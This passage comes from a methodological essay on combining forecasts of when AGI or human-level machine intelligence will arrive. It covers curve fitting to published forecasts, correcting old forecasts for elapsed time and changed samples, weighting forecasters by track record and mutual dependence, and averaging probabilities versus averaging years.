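The fitted gamma's early date comes from Karnofsky's later dates. His probability reaches 50% in about four decades and then rises only another 17 points in the next four. A gamma curve flattens that much only if its shape parameter *k* is about 0.5, and any gamma with *k* below 1 rises fastest at the start. Because *k* controls both ends of the curve, a gamma fitted to the forecast of someone who thinks AI might take centuries also gives a high probability of it arriving almost immediately.

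Including the 2036 point substantially changes the near-term estimate. A straight line from 0% in 2021 to 10% in 2036 gives 6% by 2030. Even if Karnofsky meant 15% by 2036, the line gives only 9% by 2030.

Epoch put extrapolated numbers in italics, said it had ignored the 2036 figure, and warned that the fit would probably miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs. Warnings like these are easily lost when somebody copies a number into another table. The 2060 median is safe to copy because Epoch fitted the curve to that point, and it is the only one of Karnofsky's dates that Grace and colleagues repeat.

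Epoch's refit of Samotsvety's eight forecasts changed the tail far more than the middle. The median moved from the published 2041 to 2043, while the 90% year moved from 2164 to 2104. Epoch also used a different pooling rule, so the gamma curves it fitted weren't responsible for the whole change. The curves do have one clear fault, which is that every gamma rises toward 100% and so gives a 90% year even for the two forecasters who gave none. A forecaster who gives AGI an 85% chance of ever arriving needs a curve that levels off at 85%, such as a gamma multiplied by 0.85.

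### Large surveys and small pools

In a survey like ESPAI, a fitting error has less effect on the average because each person has a tiny share of the total, errors in opposite directions cancel, and averaging probabilities limits how much one curve can contribute. Karnofsky's 24% for 2030 is 18 points above the 6% from the straight line. An error of that size in one person's curve would move the average of the 1,714 people who answered ESPAI's HLMI question by about a hundredth of a point.

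Epoch had five judgment-based sources and gave Karnofsky 12% of the weight. Changing Karnofsky's probability for 2030 from 24% to 6% would lower Epoch's combined probability by about three points. With only five sources, we also can't rely on the fitting errors to cancel out, especially if the same person fits all five curves with the same family of distributions, because the errors may all be in the same direction.

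Epoch combined the forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which protects less against inaccurate tails than an average of probabilities does. In a pool of five equally weighted sources, overstating one source's odds 777-fold multiplies the combined odds by the fifth root of 777, or nearly four. If all five sources actually gave 90%, this error would raise the combined probability to 97%, compared with 92% under a plain average.

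Curves that pass through every published point therefore make sense when there are only a few sources. The bent lognormal does this and needs only a spreadsheet. It can also be used to estimate quartiles from a wider range. In August 2026 Lifland put the 10%, 50% and 90% points for the Automated Coder at June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, or roughly 0.8, 3.4 and 44 years away. An ordinary lognormal through the outer two points has its median in late 2032, almost three years later than Lifland's. The bent lognormal passes through all three points and puts the 75% point at about 2040.

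When the points are far apart, curves that fit them all exactly can still differ a lot. Straight lines through Lifland's three points put the 75% point at about 2055, fifteen years later than the bent lognormal does, and nothing in the published forecast favours one over the other. When two reasonable curves disagree by that much, it is safest to carry both through the remaining steps.

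## Bringing forecasts made in different years up to date

A fitted curve shows what a forecaster believed on the day they answered, which can be years before anyone reads it. Respondents to the third ESPAI answered between 5 and 24 October 2023. Grace and colleagues published the results as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. That same month, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* said that researchers had released the survey "this month". Many readers would have taken 2047 for an opinion from autumn 2025, although it was already two years old. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues still used 2047 as a survey estimate for HLMI, though they said it dated from 2023.

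AI Impacts ran its survey round in December 2024, but in October 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon", and it published them only in September 2026, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports. When PYMNTS presented 2047 as news, researchers had given the earlier date of 2042 ten months before, but hardly anyone outside AI Impacts could have known. Sarma and colleagues had no newer published round to cite. Since September 2026, anyone calling 2047 the latest figure could have found a newer one on the AI Impacts website, where *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* now heads the list of rounds.

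Only the elicitation date belongs in a calculation. The 2042 figure, for example, was already 21 months old when AI Impacts published it. The publication date is still worth recording because it helps readers check whether a newer round exists. The citation date is irrelevant to the forecast, but unfortunately many charts use it.

### Years from now and calendar years

Both of ESPAI's question formats count years from the day the respondent answers. The combined 2023 forecast for HLMI was 24 years, which gives 2047 if counted from 2023. Counting from the journal publication date would give 2049.

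Rounding can also move a date by a year, though that hardly matters for an event decades away. The 2022 forecast was 37 years. Adding that to 2022 gives 2059, the date that Portfolio reports, but Grace and colleagues give 2060. They may have counted from the middle of the survey, in July 2022, and rounded up. If the 2022 date is 2060, the HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022 and 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If it is 2059, the shifts are two years and 12 years.

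When forecasts are given as years remaining, a change of mind can look larger than it was. Portfolio reports that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two forecasts, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier. People who answer "20 years" in every round are moving their expected date later by the time between rounds.

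The AI Futures Project treats a bare year as its midpoint, so "2030" becomes 2030.5, while "end of 2029" becomes 2030.0. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave a median of around the end of 2029, and in November he said "around 2030". The group's graph shows these as half a year apart, although he may not have changed his mind. "By 2030" is also ambiguous, because it can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Either reading works if applied to every source, but mixing them can hide a real revision or create a false one when forecasts are only two or three years ahead.

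### Correcting for time that has passed

Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance of happening by 2027, and 2027 arrives without it. The futures in which it came early are no longer possible, and the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up so that they add to 100% again. If *T* is the arrival date, *s* is the present and *F*(*t*) is the original probability of arrival by year *t*, the updated probability is

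*F*(*t* | *T* > *s*) = (*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

The numerator is the original forecast's probability for the years between now and *t*. The denominator is its total probability for all years from now on.

Machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the formula applies to the 2023 HLMI curve. If the present is the start of 2027, *F*(*s*) is 10%.

| Year | Original chance of HLMI by then | Chance if it has not arrived by 2027 |
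|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% |
| 2047 | 50% | 44% |
| 2110 | 80% | 78% |

The new median is the year in which the original curve reaches 55%, which is the first 10% plus half of the remaining 90%. A straight line between the 2047 and 2110 points reaches 55% in about 2057. A lognormal through the same two points rises faster at first and reaches 55% in 2052. The correction therefore moves the median five to ten years later, depending on the method of interpolation.

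Updating an old forecast to reflect that the event hasn't happened yet can never move a date earlier, because it only removes probability from the past. The effect is largest for people who expected the event soon. Once a forecaster's median date passes without the event, their old 75th percentile becomes their new median. Kokotajlo said in February 2024 that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within three years, so this would apply to that forecast in early 2027 if AGI had not arrived.

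Applying the formula also requires knowing whether the event has happened. That is easy to tell for HLMI but harder for Samotsvety's Turing test, which its forecasters were supposed to interpret "in spirit". Samotsvety's published probabilities imply about a 15% chance that the test would be passed by the start of 2027. If nothing has passed it, the correction moves the team's average median from 2041 to about 2046.

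The ESPAI curve that Adamczewski and others analyse is an average of individual curves, so a forecaster can correct either the average or each curve before averaging. In an invented example, one respondent gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2027 and 80% by 2047, and another gives 0% and 20%. Their average is 10% and 50%, as in the survey. If HLMI has not arrived by 2027, correcting the average gives 44% for 2047, while correcting each person's forecast first gives 75% and 20%, which average 47.5%. Correcting the average gives less weight to the person who expected HLMI sooner. That seems reasonable if the missed date counts against their judgment, but correcting the individual curves keeps every respondent's weight equal.

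### What people do when asked again

The correction assumes that, since answering, forecasters have learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. ESPAI provides a test of this assumption. A straight line from October 2023 to the 10% point in 2027 puts the chance of HLMI by December 2024 at about 4%. Correcting the 2023 curve for that moves the median later, to between 2049 and 2051. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024, the median had instead moved earlier, to 2042, which is seven to nine years before the corrected date.

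The surveys before that don't support a fixed rate of revision either. The forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then to 2047 in about 14 months. Even in the flat period, researchers behaved as if they had received some good news about AI progress, because with no news their date should have drifted later. The drop that followed was too large for question format to explain. The fixed-years group, which gives later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, while both groups together had put it 37 years away in 2022.

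Between 2022 and 2023, the median moved 13 years earlier, but the year with a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. Subtracting 13 years from the whole 2022 curve would have put its 10% point in 2016. Multiplying every wait, counted from the survey year, by the same factor works much better. The wait for a 10% chance fell from about seven years to four, and the wait for a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24, so both shrank to roughly 60% of their earlier length.

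A single adjustment probably can't bring forecasts for different events up to date, because their dates may have moved by different amounts or in opposite directions. Across the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the average 50% date moved only one year earlier. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. AI Impacts had asked about 18 tasks in 2016, and the dates for 15 of them have since moved later, even though the date for HLMI has moved earlier.

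Individuals' records show more of the changes in direction, because some people publish a new forecast every few months. The table gives the medians that the AI Futures Project lists for Kokotajlo and Lifland. In its April 2026 update, the group reported that both medians for TED-AI had moved a year and a half earlier, so the table subtracts that amount to get the figures for that month.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
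|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (reconstructed) | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (reconstructed) | |
| November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060, for transformative AI |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| November 2023 | 2027, for automating 99% of remote jobs | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
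| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's change from 2050 to 2030 within 2020 is the most dramatic in the table but one of the least informative. The first date is a reconstruction, and the second is for the point of no return, which could come well before AGI. Lifland's 2060 has a similar problem, since it was for transformative AI and came from his saying that his views were roughly Karnofsky's. Some entries also depend on memory. Kokotajlo's median for August 2021 comes from a later remark that it had been "something like" 2029, and Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035.

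The entries from 2024 onwards are firmer, and they change direction twice. Lifland's median moved seven years earlier between January 2024 and April 2025, four years later by November 2025, and earlier again by April 2026. Kokotajlo's stayed at 2027 for over two years before moving later through 2025. The Metaculus median for AGI shifted in a similar way. Grace and colleagues give it as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, and it was then July 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 in March. Metaculus users may well read the AI Futures Project, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems.

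Both forecasters moved their medians for the Automated Coder earlier again after April. By August, Kokotajlo's had gone from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". That statement concerns a different event and gives no probability, so it doesn't belong in the table as another AGI median.

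How useful these revisions are to other forecasters depends on the reasons for them. In April 2026 both forecasters cited new results on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Other forecasters could reasonably respond to the same evidence. But Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because of corrections to the group's own model, and those corrections should not affect someone who never relied on it.

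The November METR report on faster progress at Anthropic is harder to use for updating older forecasts. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to produce it, but according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The report changed some forecasts, but outsiders can't easily judge how much it should have changed them.

### When the people asked have changed

A survey's forecast can also change between rounds because different people answered it. Suppose half of a group expects AGI in 2035 and half in 2060, so the average is between 2047 and 2048. If people who expect 2035 make up 70% of the group in the next round, the average falls by five years, to between 2042 and 2043, even though nobody has changed their mind. ESPAI's forecast moved by as much between 2023 and 2024.

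Each ESPAI survey goes to a new set of recent authors. There were 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. In 2022 the invitations went to authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts added four more venues in 2023, the same year that the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider invitation list probably didn't cause the shift.

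That check only covers the venues. In all three of the first surveys, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America, so a change in where authors come from could also move the date. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and about 10% replied, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers also think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, having too few of them would make the 2042 date too late, and the real shift since 2023 would be larger than five years.

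LEAP avoids most of this by surveying the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth rounds raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise. Across the participants, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, and these changes partly cancel out in the modest rise in the average.

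Matching respondents between surveys may misstate how much forecasts have changed, because the people who keep answering may be more interested in AI than those who stop, and their revisions may not be typical. LEAP's repeated question also asked how large AI's impact would be by a fixed year. A higher answer is consistent with earlier AGI dates but can't be converted into a number of years, so LEAP's results can't yet be used to correct AGI dates from other forecasts.

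### Choosing a remedy

The first step is to replace each forecast with the newest one from the same source. This changes ESPAI's 2047 to 2042 and brings Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median forward to November 2027. Old forecasts that have no replacement are harder to update. In the average of four forecasts about mostly cognitive work, Samotsvety's is by far the oldest, made in January 2023 with a median of 2038.

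Dropping it is simple and easy to explain, but it removes a group with a strong forecasting record and gives more influence to the other three, including LEAP, whose date is much later. A one-year cutoff would also remove ESPAI, the only large survey of researchers.

A gentler option is to give older forecasts less weight. If a forecast's weight halves every two years, Samotsvety's counts for about a quarter as much as a new one. But this doesn't correct the date the forecast gives. It also assumes that forecasts go out of date steadily, and ESPAI's history suggests otherwise. Its 2016 forecast for HLMI was still nearly current in 2022, but its summer 2022 forecast differed by 13 years from the one made the following autumn. Developments in AI since a forecast was made are probably a better guide to how outdated it is than its age.

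The third option is to update an old forecast using the revisions of people who have answered twice. Lifland's median moved 17 years earlier between July 2022 and April 2026, but subtracting 17 years from Samotsvety's 2038 gives 2021, which is before the forecast was made in January 2023. Shrinking the wait between the forecast and its median date in proportion gives a possible answer. Lifland's wait fell from 28 years to about seven, and the same proportion would put Samotsvety's median in 2030. Kokotajlo's wait shrank far less, from about four and a half years in December 2022 to just over three, which would put Samotsvety's median in 2037. The two results differ by seven years, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo know each other and use the same model.

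| Treatment of Samotsvety's forecast | Year used | Average of the four, to the nearest year |
|---|---|---|
| Left as published | 2038 | 2039 |
| Dropped | None | 2040 |
| Given a quarter of the weight | 2038 | 2040 |
| Corrected for elapsed time only | 2043 | 2041 |
| Shortened in proportion to Lifland's or Kokotajlo's wait | 2030 or 2037 | 2037 or 2039 |

Most of the disagreement between the methods of updating is hard to see in the average, because three of the four forecasts don't change. Samotsvety's date ranges from 2030 to 2043 depending on the method. Revisions borrowed from other forecasters shouldn't be combined with the correction for elapsed time, because people who answer a second time already know that the event hasn't happened, so using both would count that fact twice.

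When calculating a combined date, it seems best to leave out an old forecast that has no newer replacement, then check how much adding it changes the result. The correction for elapsed time is most useful as a benchmark, because it shows what the date would be if nothing else had happened. Borrowed revisions are better for testing the result than for producing it, at least until a panel like LEAP has asked many people for an AGI date more than once.

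Comparing each source only with its own earlier forecasts requires no adjustments, but it gives a direction instead of a date. ESPAI's HLMI date moved five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, Metaculus' AGI date moved about seven years earlier between October 2022 and February 2026, and Lifland's moved 17 years earlier over a similar period. Kokotajlo's moved later, from 2027 in December 2022 to about mid-2029 in April 2026. His 2022 median was less than five years away and had little room to move earlier, so this exception is weak evidence against the general move towards earlier dates.

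## Choosing and weighting experts, forecasters and the public

Two groups can answer the same question on the same day and give dates years apart. Anyone combining forecasts therefore has to decide whose to include and how much weight to give each.

### Groups that answered the same question

LEAP's three groups answer the same questions at the same time, so differences between their answers don't come from the definition, the date or the question format. The table shows the median answers to four questions. The first two are from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round, and the other two are from the round described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

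| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | April–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | November–December 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
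| Capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 | November–December 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |

The groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026 but disagreed by up to nine years about the date for tasks less than three times as long. The superforecasters' medians imply that growing from 3.5 hours to eight, about 1.2 doublings, would take two years, or 20 months per doubling. The experts' medians imply 39 months per doubling, and the public's nearly eight years. Yet all three groups expected at least a doubling from 1.5 hours between April and December 2026. The median panelist may differ between the two questions, so perhaps nobody predicted quite such a sharp slowdown. But the medians are hard to reconcile unless many panelists expected some slowdown or didn't compare their two answers.

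The order of the groups also changes with the question. The public gave the latest date for eight-hour tasks and the earliest for tiny companies worth billions. In another LEAP round, superforecasters expected AI to beat them at forecasting by 2028, and the institute called them the most bullish group on this question. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, includes that summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* but argues that the full report differs greatly from it.

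Which group expects AGI sooner can also change over time, so no fixed adjustment could turn one group's dates into another's. In the 2022 XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

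The widest gap is between Anthropic's staff and the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) describes how the two August surveys differed. Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff and didn't weight the answers. The adults could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%, slightly widening the gap.

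The 39% is a share of people, so it doesn't belong on a probability curve. If every adult thought 2032 was the most likely date, the share expecting the discovery by 2030 would be zero, even if each gave it a 40% chance by then. The survey does show that the typical staff member expects the discovery by 2030 and the typical adult doesn't. Public opinion also seems to change quickly. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the public's share was 44% when Morning Consult asked again in September.

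Why the groups differ is less clear. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study, so they disagree more about future progress than about the present. Expectations rise with use. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of people who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Using AI may raise expectations, but people with high expectations may also be quicker to use it or to apply for a job at Anthropic. The staff also have a financial interest in AI's success. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations or show which group is right.

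### Who ends up in the sample

A group's forecast comes only from the members who answer. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 ESPAI responded. Suppose respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by some year, and the 90% who didn't respond would have given it 40%. The average for everyone contacted would be 41%. A larger sample wouldn't close this gap unless it included people unlike those who already respond.

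Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's respondents with the people they had invited, which gives an unusually good view of who agrees to take part. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many members worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. These figures imply that people with ties to Effective Altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees, and employees of leading AI companies about 0.4 times as likely.

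The researchers corrected for this by raking, which adjusts each respondent's weight until the sample matches the invitees on characteristics such as age, education and employer. The results hardly changed. This is not very surprising, because reducing a subgroup's share from 28% to 14% moves the overall average by only 14% of the difference between that subgroup's average and everyone else's. If people with ties to Effective Altruism expected AGI ten years sooner than the others, the correction would make the average date 1.4 years later.

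Raking can't correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents within a subgroup. If the few employees of leading companies who responded were the ones with doubts about their employers' claims, giving them more weight would make the estimate worse. Participation was especially low in industry, where 57 of the 1,640 people on the researchers' lists took part (3.5%), compared with 96 of 881 in policy research (11%).

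AI company employees have a financial stake in the answer, which bears on whether their forecasts should get more weight. A combined forecast can include them as a separate group, so that readers can see the result without them.

Selection effects are strongest when people take part because they already follow the subject. The website AI Digest recruited forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X for a survey about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The survey defined HLMI almost exactly as ESPAI does, but the researchers ESPAI surveyed at about the same time put the 50% point at 2042. AI Impacts calculated the 2042 date by averaging curves, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap of about 12 years is too large to be explained by the method of calculation.

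Charts of named forecasters probably have the same problem. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 has little reason to publish a new date every few months, so people with distant dates rarely appear. Adding more names from the same circle makes a chart look more thorough without making it more representative.

### Weighting by track record

Most readers want an accurate forecast, and a group doesn't have to be representative to give one. If forecasters make independent errors and aren't biased towards early or late dates, the best average weights each forecaster in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of that person's error. A forecaster whose errors are typically half as large as another's should therefore get four times the weight.

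The main argument for relying on superforecasters is that people who have forecast accurately tend to keep doing so. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which people with the best records in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament continued to do well in later years. LEAP pays prizes for accuracy, and the researchers plan to identify its most accurate members and compare their views of AI with everyone else's.

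So far, forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated progress. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The score is a rough measure, because the test had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post noted, and GPT-5.2 solved five. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. In the spring 2026 round, the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, and METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

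The AI Digest group did better on several measures. These were its median forecasts for the end of 2025, with the outcomes Epoch reports.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
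| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, which soon made some of the starting scores out of date and gave later respondents an advantage. Even so, this unrepresentative group was nearly right about two of the five benchmarks and too optimistic about only one. Its largest error was on revenue, which grew by $24 billion, almost twice the $12.8 billion implied by a tripling from Epoch's corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

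The same survey doesn't show whose AGI dates to trust. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, people who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and people who expected it later averaged +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Most of the later group expected HLMI in the 2030s, so the survey provides almost no information about how people who expect it in 2060 or 2100 would have scored.

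Short-range questions can distinguish between two long-range views only if those views imply different short-range forecasts. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmark progress means for the real world, so both could predict next year's benchmark scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

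Under Bayes' rule, each forecaster's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2032 and another around 2060, and they start with equal weights. If the first gave a 60% chance to a benchmark result that then occurred, and the second gave it 50%, the weights become 55% and 45%. Five independent results like that would bring them to 71% and 29%. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so five results from the same year may provide little more information than one.

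The same problem affects tests of calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as forecasters say they will. Participants in the AI Digest survey could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. In Epoch's combined figures for all seven questions with such ranges, about 77% of 906 ranges contained the answer. That is close to the 80% expected from good calibration, but the ranges concern only seven outcomes. On revenue alone, the proportion was 58%.

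The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect short-range and long-range forecasts by dividing XPT participants into four groups based on short-range accuracy and comparing each group's views on risks by 2100. This can show what accurate short-range forecasters believe about the distant future, but it would take decades to find out whether those beliefs are accurate.

The evidence probably justifies, at most, giving slightly more weight to people with better forecasting records, and only when those records concern AI. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median works quite well for combining forecasts in many settings. Elaborate weights would have to outperform the median to be worth using, and a handful of resolved questions is a poor basis for choosing them.

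### Forecasters who rely on one another

People who forecast AGI read one another's work, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Metaculus users, for example, can see the community's forecast before adding their own. Even researchers who never discuss their forecasts may share a habit of putting AGI about 15 to 25 years away. Sarma and colleagues mention this long-standing tendency, and leave open whether it explains ESPAI's shift to 2047 or whether the shift was a response to progress.

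Some forecasts draw on others. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities, and then estimates when someone could afford it. Epoch's 2023 review of timelines, which gave each source a subjective weight, included both the model and Cotra's personal forecast. If half of the personal forecast came from the model, weighting the two equally would give the model 75% of the influence. Karnofsky also drew on the model, and Lifland's 2021 forecast roughly followed Karnofsky's, so all four forecasts could depend partly on the same calculation.

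The cost of this can be calculated. Suppose *n* forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum is *n*σ² plus *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ², one term for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

Var(average) = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent forecasts that would be equally accurate:

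*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of the 15 forecasters in FutureSearch's chart have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the group is equivalent to 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9, independent forecasters. If each forecaster's typical error is ten years, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 7.3 years, compared with 2.6 years if their errors were independent.

| Number of forecasts | Effective number if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.2 | If *r* = 0.5 |
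|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The last row has as many forecasts as the 2024 ESPAI had respondents. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however many people answer. Nobody can measure *r* for AGI dates until AGI arrives, but the shared underestimates of benchmark progress suggest *r* isn't close to zero.

Correlated errors also make a group of forecasters look more certain than it should. The spread between forecasters reflects only the errors they don't share, so its expected variance is σ²(1 − *r*). For example, the 80% range of 2037 to 2045 for the mean of Samotsvety's medians assumes that the eight forecasters' errors are independent. If the correlation were 0.5, each forecaster's typical error (σ) would have to be about 12.7 years to produce the observed standard deviation of nine years, and the range would widen to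 2029 to 2053.

Discussion can correct individual forecasters' mistakes. In the Delphi method, for example, experts see anonymous summaries of one another's answers and then revise their own. But discussion can make each forecaster more accurate and still make their average less accurate, because it can also make their errors more alike. If eight independent forecasters each have a typical error of 20 years, their average has a typical error of about 7 years. If discussion reduces each person's typical error to 12 years but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the average has a typical error of 9 years. Collecting answers before and after discussion would let someone average the first set and still learn from the second.

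For published forecasts, the simplest remedy is to group sources that rely on each other and split one weight among them. Without Samotsvety's old forecast, three forecasts about mostly cognitive work remain: LEAP's, at 2057 without its condition; Alexander's, at 2034; and Kokotajlo's, at late 2028 after adding a year to approximate TED-AI. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his forecast and Kokotajlo's belong in one group.

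| Weighting | LEAP's share | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each of the three | One third | 2040 |
| Lifland's mid-2033 added as a fourth source | One quarter | 2038 |
| Half for LEAP, half shared by Alexander and Kokotajlo | One half | 2044 |
| One vote per person | Nearly all | 2057 |

Adding Lifland's forecast moves the average two years earlier, even though Alexander's forecast already reflects Lifland's opinion. Giving each person one vote puts too much weight on the LEAP panel, because it treats the panelists' errors as independent. Having Alexander and Kokotajlo share a weight is easier to defend than either, but it gives half the total to the LEAP panel, whose experts have underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks. Correcting for dependence between forecasters makes the combined date later. Correcting for the panel's past underestimates would then bring the date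 forward, but the benchmark results aren't enough to determine by how much.

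## Pooling the distributions into one

Averaging the forecasters' medians uses only one point from each distribution. Calculating a combined probability that advanced AI arrives by 2030, or a combined 90% date, requires a rule for pooling the whole distributions. The first choice is whether to average the forecasters' probabilities for a given year or their years for a given probability.

To average probabilities, choose a year, average the chances that the forecasters give for it, and repeat for every other year. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first forecaster's probability by year *t*, and *w*₁ is that forecaster's share of the weight, the pooled curve is

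*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*t*)

To average years, choose a probability and average the years in which the forecasters' curves reach it. If *T*₁(*p*) is the year in which the first curve reaches probability *p*,

*T*(*p*) = *w*₁*T*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*T*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*T*ₙ(*p*)

Linear pooling, or vertical averaging, averages the forecasts' probabilities for each date, while quantile averaging, or horizontal averaging, averages their dates at each probability. An average of medians is quantile averaging at the 50% level.

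Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, another is sure it will arrive between 2040 and 2090, and each considers every date in their range equally likely.

| Curve | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Second forecaster | 2045 | 2065 | 2085 |
| Average of probabilities | 2032 | 2040 | 2080 |
| Average of years | 2038 | 2050 | 2062 |

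Averaging probabilities gives an 80% range 48 years wide, and averaging years gives one 24 years wide, although the mean arrival date is 2050 under both. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging years gives the lower variance. The difference comes from disagreement between forecasters. If one forecaster were certain of 2035 and the other of 2065, averaging probabilities would give each year a 50% chance, while averaging years would make 2050 certain, though both had ruled that year out.

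### Which direction to average in

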